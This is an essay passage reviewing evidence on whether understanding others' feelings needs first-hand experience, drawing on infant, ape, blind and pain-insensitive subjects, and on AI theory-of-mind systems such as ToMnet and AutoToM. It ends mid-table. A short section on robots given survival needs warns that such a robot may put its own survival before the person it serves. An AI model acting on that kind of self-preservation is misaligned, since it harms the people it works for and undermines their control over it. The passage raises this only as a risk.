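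The adult in the second experiment was wearing the ordinary opaque cloth, so the infants who followed her gaze were wrong about what she could see. They had learned something true about one cloth and applied it to another that looked the same. Their experience changed what they attributed to her and made it less accurate.

Meltzoff and Brooks offer three interpretations of what the infants learned. The infants may have attributed their own inner experience of seeing or not seeing to the adult. They may have learned that one can't see through the cloth. Or they may have learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object have to be arranged for the viewer to see the object. Meltzoff and Brooks favour the third interpretation, in which the infants learned a small causal model that applies equally to oneself and others. A robot with a camera could learn it too, by covering its lens and finding that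 the picture goes dark. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* models the blindfold experiments by adding one yes-or-no variable to a network of probabilities.

These experiments don't show that infants need to wear a blindfold themselves to understand one. Meltzoff and Brooks think infants might also learn from watching a blindfolded adult fumble for things. They suggest that infants combine their own experience with what they learn from watching others.

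### From what someone sees to what they believe

Knowing that someone can't see is only a step towards knowing that they have a false belief. In 2011, researchers tested whether 36 eighteen-month-olds understood both. Half had played with an opaque blindfold and half with a trick one they could see through. All of them then watched the same video, in which a puppet put a toy in the left of two boxes while a woman watched from behind a panel with two windows. She put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. After she removed the blindfold, the windows lit up, which in earlier clips had meant that she was about to reach through one of them.

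Of the 18 infants who had played with the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the left window, where she would reach if she thought the toy was still there. Only 6 of the other 18 did. If she had seen the puppet take the toy, she would have had no reason to prefer either box.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), adapted the test for 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape saw an experimenter put food and objects behind a cloth-covered frame. The cloth was opaque for about half the apes and translucent from close up for the rest. All the apes then watched a video in which an ape-like character hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. After the man went behind what looked like the same barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he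 reached between the two boxes for six seconds without showing which he would choose.

Thirty of the apes looked at the boxes during those six seconds. The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, and the other apes showed no reliable preference. The two groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first.

None of the apes had seen anyone use such a barrier before, so they can't have learned from watching how people behave around it. But they may have learned only that the barrier interrupts the line between a person's eyes and an object, and combined this with the rule that people search where they last had a clear view. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't rule this out. Earlier tests of the same idea gave mixed results. Chimpanzees didn't beg more from a person whose visor they knew was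 transparent than from one whose visor was opaque. But when competing for food, they used what they knew about a screen to decide which food to steal. Dogs failed a similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024).

The looking method has a poor record with young children. The infant and ape experiments both adapted a test that Southgate, Senju and Csibra published in 2007. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated that test with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and two of the original researchers took part. Only 49 children qualified for the main analysis, and 22 of them looked first to the correct side, which is no better than chance. The children often failed to anticipate even when the woman in the test had a true belief. *Action anticipation based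 on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) used a newer test in many laboratories. The 703 adults looked differently depending on whether someone knew where an object was, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference.

These failures don't refute the blindfold experiment with the video, since both groups of infants watched the same clip and looked in different directions. But each group had only 18 infants and the method is unreliable, so the finding about beliefs is much less secure than the finding about sight. The method has worked better with apes. Kano and colleagues' opaque condition reproduced the preference that they and others had found in 2016, though again in how long the apes looked rather than where they looked first.

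### Infants who could suddenly pick things up

Three-month-olds can't yet reach out and grasp a toy. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 30 infants of this age mittens covered in Velcro, which let them pick up a toy bear or ball by swiping at it. Fifteen wore the mittens for 200 seconds before watching a woman reach for toys, and the other fifteen wore them only afterwards.

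The woman reached for the same toy in the same place until the infants lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys. Infants who understood that she wanted the bear should have been more surprised, and looked longer, when she reached for the ball in the old place than when she reached for the bear in its new place. Eleven of the 15 infants who had already worn the mittens looked longer when she changed toys, compared with 4 of the 15 who hadn't. Within the trained group, the effect was larger for infants who had spent more time touching a toy while looking at it (correlation 0.57), but it was not significantly related to how long they had looked at the toys without touching them.

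Other researchers have replicated the main result. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first mittens experiment and found effects in six independent samples on how infants see other people's actions. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), infants who had practised using a cane as a tool were more likely to copy the goal of an adult who used one.

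It isn't clear why the mittens work. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found only weak evidence that the mittens improve reaching, which weakens the obvious explanation that infants learn to reach and then recognise reaching in others. In one of the experiments they reviewed, infants who had trained with one set of toys didn't recognise the goal when the adult reached for different toys. So this experience isn't sufficient even for the simple judgement that someone wants a particular toy.

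Infants may instead learn that touching a toy with a mitten makes the toy move. If so, they could perhaps learn it by watching. Biro and Leslie showed infants a Velcro-tipped rod picking up toys, and this had much the same effect as wearing the mittens.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) offers a different explanation of why untrained infants fail the original test. A woman who keeps reaching for a bear on the left may want the bear, or she may want to touch whatever is on the left. Both goals predict the same movement, so her reaches alone can't identify which one she has, and the goal an infant infers depends on what they thought beforehand.

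Suppose an older infant starts out 90% sure that people reach for particular objects. The reaches fit both goals equally well, so the infant stays 90% sure and is surprised when the woman picks the ball. A three-month-old who starts at 50% stays there and finds neither change surprising. On this account, the younger infant understands that the woman has a goal but can't tell which one it is.

Woo and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 117 three-month-olds. In the first, which left the goal ambiguous, 20 infants looked for about 22 seconds on average whether the woman reached for a new object or to a new place. In later experiments, she either reached for the same object wherever it was or always reached to the same place, whatever was there. The infants learned which goal she had and looked longer when she abandoned it. They did not infer a goal when her movements were passive.

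These infants could work out what a reach was for without being able to reach for anything themselves, but they needed clearer evidence than older infants do. Experience may therefore supply a good starting guess about what people usually want, which matters most when somebody's behaviour fits several explanations. This interpretation also makes the most sense of van den Berg and Gredebäck's review, in which infants without any training can already tell whether a reach is efficient, but the effect is larger in infants who have worn the mittens.

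### People who have never seen

Infants who can't reach will soon learn to, so adults blind from birth provide a stricter test. They reason about sight all their lives without ever having seen. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* points out that a blind child misses other people's facial expressions and movements as well as the experience of seeing.

Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned the brains of sighted adults and adults born blind as they listened to stories. Some stories were about what people believed, and others were about bodily sensations or involved no people. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* reports that in both groups, the same regions responded selectively to other people's thoughts, including the temporoparietal junction on each side of the brain. These regions responded in the same way to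 beliefs that a character had formed by seeing something.

People can use the same brain region without having the same understanding, so in 2014 Jorie Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe looked at the pattern of activity within the right temporoparietal junction. In both sighted and blind participants, the pattern differed depending on whether a character in a story learned something by sight or by hearing. The groups in both studies were small, but the results suggest that people who have never seen still represent seeing as a distinct source of knowledge.

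The evidence from children is less uniform. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave false-belief tasks to 116 children aged 7 to 10. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the 33 with partial sight scored in between. The gap between the totally blind and sighted children depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no deficit on verbal tasks, but many of its participants were older and could have outgrown an early delay. Some earlier research found delays only in children whose blindness had a neural cause rather than one in the eyes.

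If totally blind children do learn about beliefs more slowly, the reason may be that they can't see other people's faces and gestures, rather than that they have no sight of their own to draw on. These studies can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they do show that children can eventually learn about beliefs without sight.

Colour is a harder case than sight in general, because blind people can't detect it by touch or hearing. In 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But when asked whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour, both groups thought this more likely for two bananas or two stop signs than for two cars. Both extended this reasoning to invented objects. They also gave similar explanations, saying that a banana's colour depends on the kind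 of thing it is, a stop sign's on its purpose, and a car's on somebody's taste. These findings are nearly the opposite of what John Locke thought, which was that someone born blind might memorise facts about colours but couldn't understand them.

So the blind participants knew some of the facts less well but had much the same causal model.

According to *Consensus Paper*, many blind people also know how colours relate to each other, and can say that red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age felt that red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

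Finer details are more likely to be missing. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. People have little reason to mention that second comparison in conversation. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when asked to sort them.

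### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They break bones and burn themselves without noticing, so they have to judge other people's injuries without any memory of feeling pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested twelve of them.

When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' estimates of the pain were in the same range as other people's. The patients also recognised pain from facial expressions about as well. But when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower estimates and felt less aversion than other people. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher estimates, but people who could feel pain showed no such link.

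The patients therefore had little trouble with pain that somebody described or showed, but they had trouble judging its strength from the event alone. A person who has been burned can use the memory to estimate how much a hot pan would hurt someone else. The patients seem to have had no such memories to use, and only the more empathic among them made up for it. Experience wasn't necessary for knowing that injuries hurt, but it helped in judging how much.

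Danziger and two colleagues scanned patients who had never felt pain in a study published in 2009. *Walking a fine line* reports that when the patients saw other people in pain, they showed activity in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, as did the comparison group. These areas also respond to one's own pain, and simulation theorists had taken the overlap as a sign that people understand others' pain by partly reproducing it. The patients can't have been reproducing a pain they had never felt. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that the patients also used other areas at the front of the brain, so they may have reached the same result by more deliberate reasoning. The insula and cingulate may also respond to anything that demands attention, in which case their activity is weak evidence of a response to pain in particular.

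Researchers have tried temporarily dulling pain in people who normally feel it. The title of the hypnosis study indicates that this reduced their brain responses to other people's pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports a different result from 45 people who were given a fake painkilling gel that made one hand less sensitive, then shown pictures of injured left and right hands. The participants felt no less empathy for injuries to the hand that matched their own numbed one, and their brain activity didn't differ either. They could still judge what the pain would be like for someone else while feeling less of it themselves, perhaps because they remembered it.

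### What language supplies

Blind people learn about colour, and people who cannot feel pain learn about pain, largely from what others say. If language can replace a missing experience, people with plenty of social experience but little language might be worse at understanding other minds. The history of Nicaraguan Sign Language let researchers test this.

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no common sign language. Deaf children began to develop one when new schools brought them together, and each younger group that arrived made it richer. Its first users grew up with a simpler language than those who came about ten years later. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two groups in a 2009 study, using a false-belief task that required little language so that a small vocabulary wouldn't by itself cause a wrong answer.

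The older signers, who were adults by then, used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and mostly failed the task. The younger ones used more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

The older signers had lived among other people for more than twenty years and had surely discovered that some of their own beliefs were false. This experience wasn't enough for them to pass a task that most four-year-olds pass. The groups were small and the researchers couldn't assign people to a language at random, so something else about the older signers' childhoods may have contributed. But their later improvement is hard to explain without language, because it happened when they were already adults.

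Like the two-year-olds in Saxe's argument, the signers had beliefs of their own, but this wasn't enough for them to understand other people's. Talk about mental states may supply part of what was missing. That is encouraging for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of such talk, although the signers used language to make sense of a social life they already had.

### When having been through it doesn't help

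In 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues studied new mothers to test the common assumption that someone who has been through a hardship will understand others who are going through it. They filmed new mothers talking about having a baby, and the mothers reported what they had been thinking at various points. Other women then watched the films and tried to guess these thoughts. Some were new mothers themselves, some were pregnant and some had never been pregnant.

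Women who had been new mothers themselves felt more concern for the mothers they watched, but they guessed the mothers' thoughts about as accurately as other women did. One reason may be that new mothers think about different things. A woman who found the first weeks lonely might guess that another mother is thinking about loneliness when that mother is mainly worried about money.

Experience can also reduce sympathy. In 2015, Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported five experiments on how people react to someone who fails to cope with a hardship. In one, people who had signed up to jump into an icy lake read about a man who backed out at the last moment. Those who read the story a week after their own jump had less compassion for him than those who read it before jumping. In another, people who had overcome unemployment judged an unemployed man who turned to selling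 drugs more harshly than did people who were still unemployed or had never lost a job.

The researchers' explanation is that people remember getting through a hardship but struggle to recall how bad it felt. Someone who quit gambling years ago may therefore think that a man who gambled away his savings could easily have stopped. But the effect depended on the other person failing to cope. People who had been bullied had more compassion than others for a bullied teenager who was coping well, and less for one who lashed out. The experiments also measured compassion, not accuracy in understanding others. Someone who judges the man harshly might still predict correctly what he will feel and do next.

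Having a lot of pain doesn't necessarily increase empathy. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) found that people with spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on questionnaires about perspective-taking and concern for others, and that chronic pain was associated with less willingness to help. The injury itself may partly explain this, since it interrupts signals between the body and the brain.

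In all these studies, people might have done better if they had tried harder to imagine the other person's situation. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this in 25 experiments published in 2018. They compared the accuracy of participants who were asked to put themselves in another person's place with that of participants who were not. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, spotting lies and fake smiles, and predicting a spouse's preferences.

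Most people who heard about the tasks beforehand expected that telling participants to imagine the other person's perspective would help. The experiments gave no consistent evidence that it did. Overall, the instruction slightly lowered accuracy, and it sometimes made participants more confident. Participants relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining their perspective did not.

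The comparison tests deliberate imagination rather than experience, and participants without the instruction may have been imagining the other person's perspective anyway. Even so, it suggests that what people lack is usually information about the particular person. A colleague of the woman whose friend betrayed her may vividly remember being betrayed himself, but he can't tell from that memory whether she is angrier about the lie or about losing the friendship, though he can find out by asking her.

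### Without a body or feelings

Every person and animal in these studies had a body and some feelings. People born blind can hear a door slam and feel where a chair is, so they know what it is to perceive something that someone else has missed. People who can't feel pain can be frightened, lonely or disappointed, and may understand pain partly by comparing it with those states. The studies are good evidence that people can understand a particular experience without having had it, but none tests a mind with neither a body nor feelings.

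Language models trained only on text come closer, at least where the body is concerned. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared several models with people on about 4,400 words. The models answered the same questions as thousands of people in existing surveys, who had rated words on many scales, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is, how strongly people experience it by sight, smell or touch, and how much it involves the hands or feet.

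The models' ratings were most like people's on scales that had little to do with the senses, including the emotional ones. They were less similar on the sensory scales, and least similar on those for bodily movement. Models also trained on pictures were closer to people on the scales related to vision. We would expect roughly this pattern if text conveys how people feel about things better than what their bodies do with them, since people often write that a funeral is sad but seldom describe which muscles they use to pick a flower.

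Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. But the models' low scores don't necessarily show the limit of what text can teach. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that further training on a sample of people's sensory ratings, a purely numerical record of their experience, substantially improved a model's answers for other words.

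The ratings describe isolated words, so they don't test whether a model can work out from a woman's beliefs and wants why she is upset about a particular betrayal. A model's lack of a body seems to matter less for the usual emotional quality of an event than for the feel of a flower stem or the effort of climbing stairs.

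## How to build an agent that models why someone feels as they do

An agent that models why someone is upset has to infer what the person believes and wants, and then work out how events look to them as a result. Houlihan and colleagues' model of *Golden Balls* does both, but only for one game and with variables that researchers chose by hand. Most other systems handle a wider range of situations but model only beliefs and goals, not emotions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 methods and finds that researchers mostly study mental states separately, without modelling how beliefs, goals and emotions affect one another.

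### Learning to predict agents by watching them

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict simulated agents from recordings of their behaviour. The agents moved around small grid worlds and picked up coloured objects. One part of ToMnet summarised an agent's earlier episodes as a list of numbers that roughly described its character. Another part summarised the agent's actions so far in the current episode. The last part combined these summaries with the current layout to give a probability for each next move and each object the agent might take. Training on many different agents improved ToMnet's accuracy enough that it could predict a new agent from a few episodes.

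The researchers also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally task. An agent with a narrow field of view had to visit one spot before going to its favourite object, and the researchers sometimes swapped the objects during the visit. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it went back to where its favourite had been, and ToMnet learned to predict this.

ToMnet doesn't need anyone to list an agent's beliefs and desires, but they are hard to find in it afterwards. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, point out that summaries like ToMnet's may mix the two together, so a user can't change one belief and see how the prediction changes. They built a network that keeps beliefs and desires separate, and used it to model simulated walkers that travelled between 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each walker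 had fixed preferences and a list of places it believed to be open. All the places were in fact open, so a walker that thought a café had shut was wrong.

The network takes in ten of a walker's earlier trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates the walker's preferences from the earlier trips. It then compares those trips with the recent ones to estimate which places the walker thinks are closed, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may believe it has shut. The last part of the network predicts the destination using only these two estimates and the current path. A researcher can therefore edit an estimate and rerun the last part to get a new prediction.

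Halfway through a trip, the network picked the right destination out of 24 36.3% of the time. A Bayesian program with a built-in assumption that walkers take nearly the shortest route was right 34.8% of the time. By the end of the trip, the Bayesian program was right 93.1% of the time and the network 55.6%.

The edits mostly changed the predictions as intended. Replacing a walker's estimated preferences with a wish for one kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to such a place by 34 percentage points on average. Marking the walker's real destination as closed lowered the predicted probability of going there, but didn't consistently raise the probability of going to open places of the same kind.

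The network was poor at inferring beliefs, scoring only 33.3 out of 100 on F1 for identifying the places a walker believed to be closed. Removing the belief part changed its accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, so in this world, where walkers were wrong about at most five places, a network could predict behaviour about as well without representing beliefs. Doering and colleagues had to train the belief part separately, using the walkers' true beliefs from the simulator. Nobody has such labels for real people, and the researchers don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough to train it.

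People who hide their feelings pose a further problem. According to *MetaMind* (2026), most theory-of-mind methods are sensitive to strategic behaviour when the observer can see only part of the situation.

### A language model that chooses the variables

A Bayesian model of a person has named variables from the start, but somebody has to choose them for each new situation. A language model can help by suggesting, for example, what a florist might want or believe.

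In 2024, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues combined the two approaches in a program called BIP-ALM. They tested it on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about videos and descriptions of people looking for things at home. In one question, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it, and the program has to judge whether she was looking for chips. The program converts the video and text into a shared description of the scene and her actions. A language model then estimates how likely each action would be if Mary had a particular goal and belief, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into probabilities for her goal. Closing the cabinet would be odd if she wanted chips, so the program lowers the probability of that goal.

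BIP-ALM always uses the same variables and relies on handwritten rules for updating beliefs. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose the variables as well. One of its test stories is about Kavya, a florist who wants to make a bouquet of fresh roses. She sees some roses in her shop that look fresh. Without her knowing, a monkey sneaks in and nibbles the petals. Kavya then starts arranging the bouquet with those roses. The question is whether she believes they are fresh or damaged.

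AutoToM works through the story like this:

1. The language model extracts what an observer could see: the petals are damaged, and Kavya is arranging the roses.
2. It proposes a small model with two hidden variables, what Kavya has observed and what she believes.
3. It suggests possible values for each hidden variable, such as "the roses are fresh" and "the roses are damaged" for her belief, and the program discards values that fit the rest of the story badly.
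4. It estimates the probability of each link, such as how likely Kavya is to have noticed the damage. The program combines these estimates and gets a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh.
5. The program scores the model and finds it too uncertain.
6. It tries adding other variables and keeps those that improve the score. Here it adds Kavya's goal and takes her action into account, which raises the probability to 97%. The score is now good enough, so the program answers "fresh".

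If the score had stayed too low, the program would have included an earlier moment of the story and tried again. The score is

**U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables), where H = −Σ p ln p**

The entropy H measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The first model scored −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the required −0.693. The larger model had three hidden variables but was much more certain, so it scored −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195.

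Knowing Kavya's goal helps the agent infer what she believes from what she does. Without it, the agent would have no reason to expect her to avoid damaged roses. Suppose a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would use the roses with probability 0.9 if she thinks they are fresh, and 0.03 if she thinks they are damaged. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Kavya uses the roses, the probability that she thinks they are fresh is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.03), or about 97%.

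AutoToM answered 82.4% of questions correctly across five sets, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 63.4% on its own. Using the same standard variables for every question lowered AutoToM's score to 72.6%, so choosing variables for each question helped. BIP-ALM, also with GPT-4o, got 50.3% on the set that includes Kavya's story, which is no better than guessing between two answers. AutoToM's drawback is that it calls the language model about 27 times per question.

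Zhang and colleagues also used AutoToM to help a simulated agent with chores such as setting the table. A helper watched the agent, inferred its goal and joined in. The chores went 27.7% faster than without help when AutoToM inferred the goal, compared with 6.8% when GPT-4o did and 6.3% when the helper picked a goal at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoToM's better estimates of how likely each goal was, which let the helper choose actions that took its uncertainty about the goal into account.

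But AutoToM can be confident and wrong. In another story, a chef called Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice mistakenly replaces the peanut butter with tomato paste. The program assigned a very high probability to Kofi believing the soup contained tomato paste, because the language model had wrongly listed this among his observations. The score can't reveal such an error because it measures certainty rather than accuracy. A user can find the error by reading the variables, and when a user pointed it out, the program corrected its answer.

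AutoToM can choose among observations, beliefs, goals and beliefs about other people's beliefs, but not appraisals or emotions. A builder could add those using the formulas for Split or Steal. Suppose a beautiful bouquet is worth 10 to Kavya and a ruined one is worth 0. If she believes the roses are fresh, she expects 10, so noticing the damage gives her a prediction error of −10. If she already knew about the damage, the error is zero. AutoToM gives a 97% probability that she believes the roses are fresh, so the expected error is −9.7 and the program should predict that she will be disappointed. The same calculation would have failed for Kofi, because a program that inferred he knew about the tomato paste would predict that he would taste the soup without surprise.

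*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a related design that leaves less of the calculation to the language model. The language model writes the model of the agent, and a conventional program does the inference. The program lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, and treats each one as a possible agent. At each step, it updates what each possible agent would believe and calculates how good each action would look to that agent. The arithmetic is reliable, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, four goals, three rewards, three costs and five initial beliefs make 180 possible agents.

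### Agents that use their own choices or their own face

Simulation theory suggests another source of predictions, namely the agent's own way of choosing. In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained game-playing agents to work out another player's goal in this way. Each agent had a policy, a network that took in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal, and gave a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent ran its own policy from the other player's position and looked for the goal that made the observed moves most likely. In simplified form:

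**guessed goal = the z that maximises Σ log P_own(action | situation, z)**

In one game, two players collected coins in three colours. Each player was assigned a colour and knew only its own. Both gained from coins in either player's colour and lost from coins in the third. If the other player kept going for blue coins, an agent could use its own policy to work out which goal would make the agent itself do the same.

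Like any simulation, the method depends on the two players choosing in similar ways. The possible goals also have to be known in advance. Still, the method may be one answer to Cuzzolin's question of how a theory of mind learned from observation could cope with rare cases, because an agent can run its own policy on a situation it has never seen anyone else in.

Vitale, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Affective Facial Expression Processing via Simulation*, applied simulation to faces. Their program has a computer-generated face of its own with ten expressions, including fear, delight and a fake smile. When it receives a picture of someone else, it redraws the expression on its own face. It then searches a two-dimensional map of its own expressions for the point that produces the closest match:

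**x\* = the x that maximises similarity(own face generated from x, own face redrawn from the picture)**

The point x\* stands for the internal state that would give the observer the same expression. Vitale and colleagues tested the program on 280 synthetic pictures of 28 faces. Its closest match among ten expressions was correct 67.1% of the time, versus 52.5% for comparing the pictures directly. It recognised only 7 of 28 sad faces and mistook 17 for neutral ones. It recognised fewer surprised faces than the direct comparison did, 13 versus 17.

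The program's "internal state" is a pair of coordinates learned from pictures of a face, so it simulates facial expressions without having any feelings. Vitale and colleagues left naming the emotion and accounting for context to a later step. They also mention a patient with facial paralysis who recognised emotions normally, which suggests that people don't have to move their own faces to recognise emotions. Even a perfect version of the program would only identify someone's expression, so it couldn't distinguish the betrayed woman from the gambler if they looked equally sad.

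### Machines with needs of their own

Raileanu's agents had goals, but failing to reach them did not harm the agents. In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to look after themselves. To survive, living things have to keep conditions such as temperature and energy within limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggested making robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect damage to its body and events would be good or bad for it.

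A simple version of such a need is the squared distance between a robot's current energy h and its ideal level h\*:

**need = (h\* − h)²**

If the ideal charge is 80% and the battery is at 30%, the need is 50² = 2,500. Charging to 40% reduces the need by 900. The same amount of electricity would reduce it by only 100 if the battery started at 70%. An event's value therefore depends on the robot's state, much as a person's appraisal of an event depends on their concerns.

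In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that machines that can work out people's feelings without sharing them may behave like sociopaths. They proposed making machines vulnerable so that the machines could feel for others as well as understand them.

Yoshida and Man tested part of this idea in 2024 with simulated agents that had to keep their own energy up. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state. For others, the partner's distress also worsened their own state. In three simple environments, agents helped their partners only if the partner's distress affected them too, because observing it gave them no reason to act.

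This is evidence that sharing a need can make an agent helpful, but not that having needs improves understanding, because the simulation supplied the partner's internal state directly and the agents never had to infer or explain it. A robot's needs may also be too unlike a person's to help much. Knowing how a low battery changes its own priorities would help a robot more with understanding hunger than with understanding betrayal.

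Giving machines needs of their own also has risks. A robot that has to protect itself may put its own survival before the person it is supposed to help. If its needs came with real feelings, its builders would have created something that could suffer. A builder who only wants the robot to explain people's emotions would have to show that these needs add something missing from a model learned from people's own accounts.

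### Asking the person

People can often tell an agent what is wrong. In experiments by Eyal and colleagues, talking to someone helped participants understand that person more accurately, while trying to imagine the person's perspective didn't. An agent can apply Bayes' rule to a person's answer, just as it can to their actions.

Suppose an agent thinks that the woman whose friend betrayed her is equally likely to be most upset about the lie or about losing the friendship. It asks her, and she says it's the lie. If people name the real reason 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time, the probability that the lie upset her most rises from 50% to 80%.

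The agent can also work out whether the question is worth asking. Suppose responding to the right cause is worth 10 and responding to the wrong one is worth nothing. The agent can expect 5 without asking and 8 after asking, so it should ask if the harm of bothering her is less than 3. If it were already 95% sure, this question would gain it nothing, because even after a surprising answer it would still respond to the same cause.

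*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot with most of the necessary parts, although its variables are building plans rather than feelings. A person and the robot build something together, but the robot doesn't know what the person is trying to make. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they did. The robot's planner and conversation module both receive the resulting probabilities, so the robot can use its uncertainty when deciding what to say as well as what to build.

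Appraisal theory suggests what to ask someone about their feelings. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tests a prompt that takes a language model through a person's situation in five stages: what it means to them, what they wanted and expected, how it departed from their expectations, how they appraise it, and how all this fits together. A companion agent could use the same list to find what it is least sure about and ask about that, instead of asking "How do you feel?" and getting a label.

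An agent can ask someone why they are upset, but the answer may be wrong. The person may not know, may prefer not to say, or may agree with whatever the question suggests. The agent therefore also needs a model of how people answer, because "I'm fine" is weak evidence that somebody is fine. It still needs a causal model of why people feel as they do, but asking gives that model information about the person that general knowledge can't supply.

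### When another mind is worth modelling

Both questions and calculations take time, and many situations need neither. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) asks when an agent in a conflict should reason about another mind at all. Gurney gives the example of ASIST, a US defence research programme that developed AI coaches for search and rescue teams. The coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant because the teams could do well without much social reasoning. Other researchers found that reasoning about others' beliefs about one's own thoughts helps in unpredictable negotiations but can be harmful in simpler ones.

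In Gurney's model, an agent starts reasoning about its opponent's mind if

**λ₁ · IA + λ₂ · (1 − AT) + λ₃ · |RS − 1| > θ**

IA, or information asymmetry, is how much the two sides' information differs, from 0 to 1. AT, or accessible tractability, is how well the agent can find a solution by analysis alone, also from 0 to 1. RS is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The weights λ and the threshold θ are still to be determined. Under a further rule, the agent is more likely to accept the result when it has strong signals about the opponent and good reasoning abilities, and less likely when the conflict is complex.

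Suppose the weights and the threshold are all 1. An agent arguing about a refund with clear, published rules might have IA = 0.1, AT = 0.9 and RS = 1. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the agent should just apply the rules. In a dispute between neighbours with IA = 0.8, AT = 0.2 and RS = 1.2, the total is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8, which is above the threshold, so it is worth working out what the neighbour believes and wants.

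The formula doesn't quite match Gurney's description. Gurney calls information asymmetry a necessary condition, since without it there is nothing to find out about the other mind. But a difficult chess position, with no hidden information, could have IA = 0, AT = 0.1 and RS = 1.5. The formula would then give 1.4, enough to trigger the reasoning. Multiplying the other terms by IA would fix this, and Gurney leaves the choice to future simulations. RS is also a questionable measure. Gurney treats a value far from 1 as a sign that the agent has misjudged its opponent, but an agent that correctly recognises a weaker opponent would also get such a value.

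The model is still purely theoretical, and Gurney hasn't yet simulated it. It covers a single conflict between two agents. It also deals only with how accurately an agent judges its opponent, so a builder would have to add how much a mistake matters. Misjudging why someone is in despair could do much more harm than misjudging why a customer wants a refund, which usually does little.

Some designs adjust the amount of reasoning as they go. AutoToM starts with few variables and adds more only if the answer is still too uncertain. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes a method by Pöppel and colleagues that switches between simplified models of a person's beliefs depending on how surprising the person's behaviour is. A companion agent could similarly use a routine response until someone reacts unexpectedly.

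### Testing for a causal model

A builder can't tell from one kind of question whether an agent has a causal model of someone's feelings. The woman whose friend revealed her secret could serve for five different tests:

| Ability | Example question | How to rule out a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an emotion | How will she feel when she finds out? | Include a version in which she wanted people to know |
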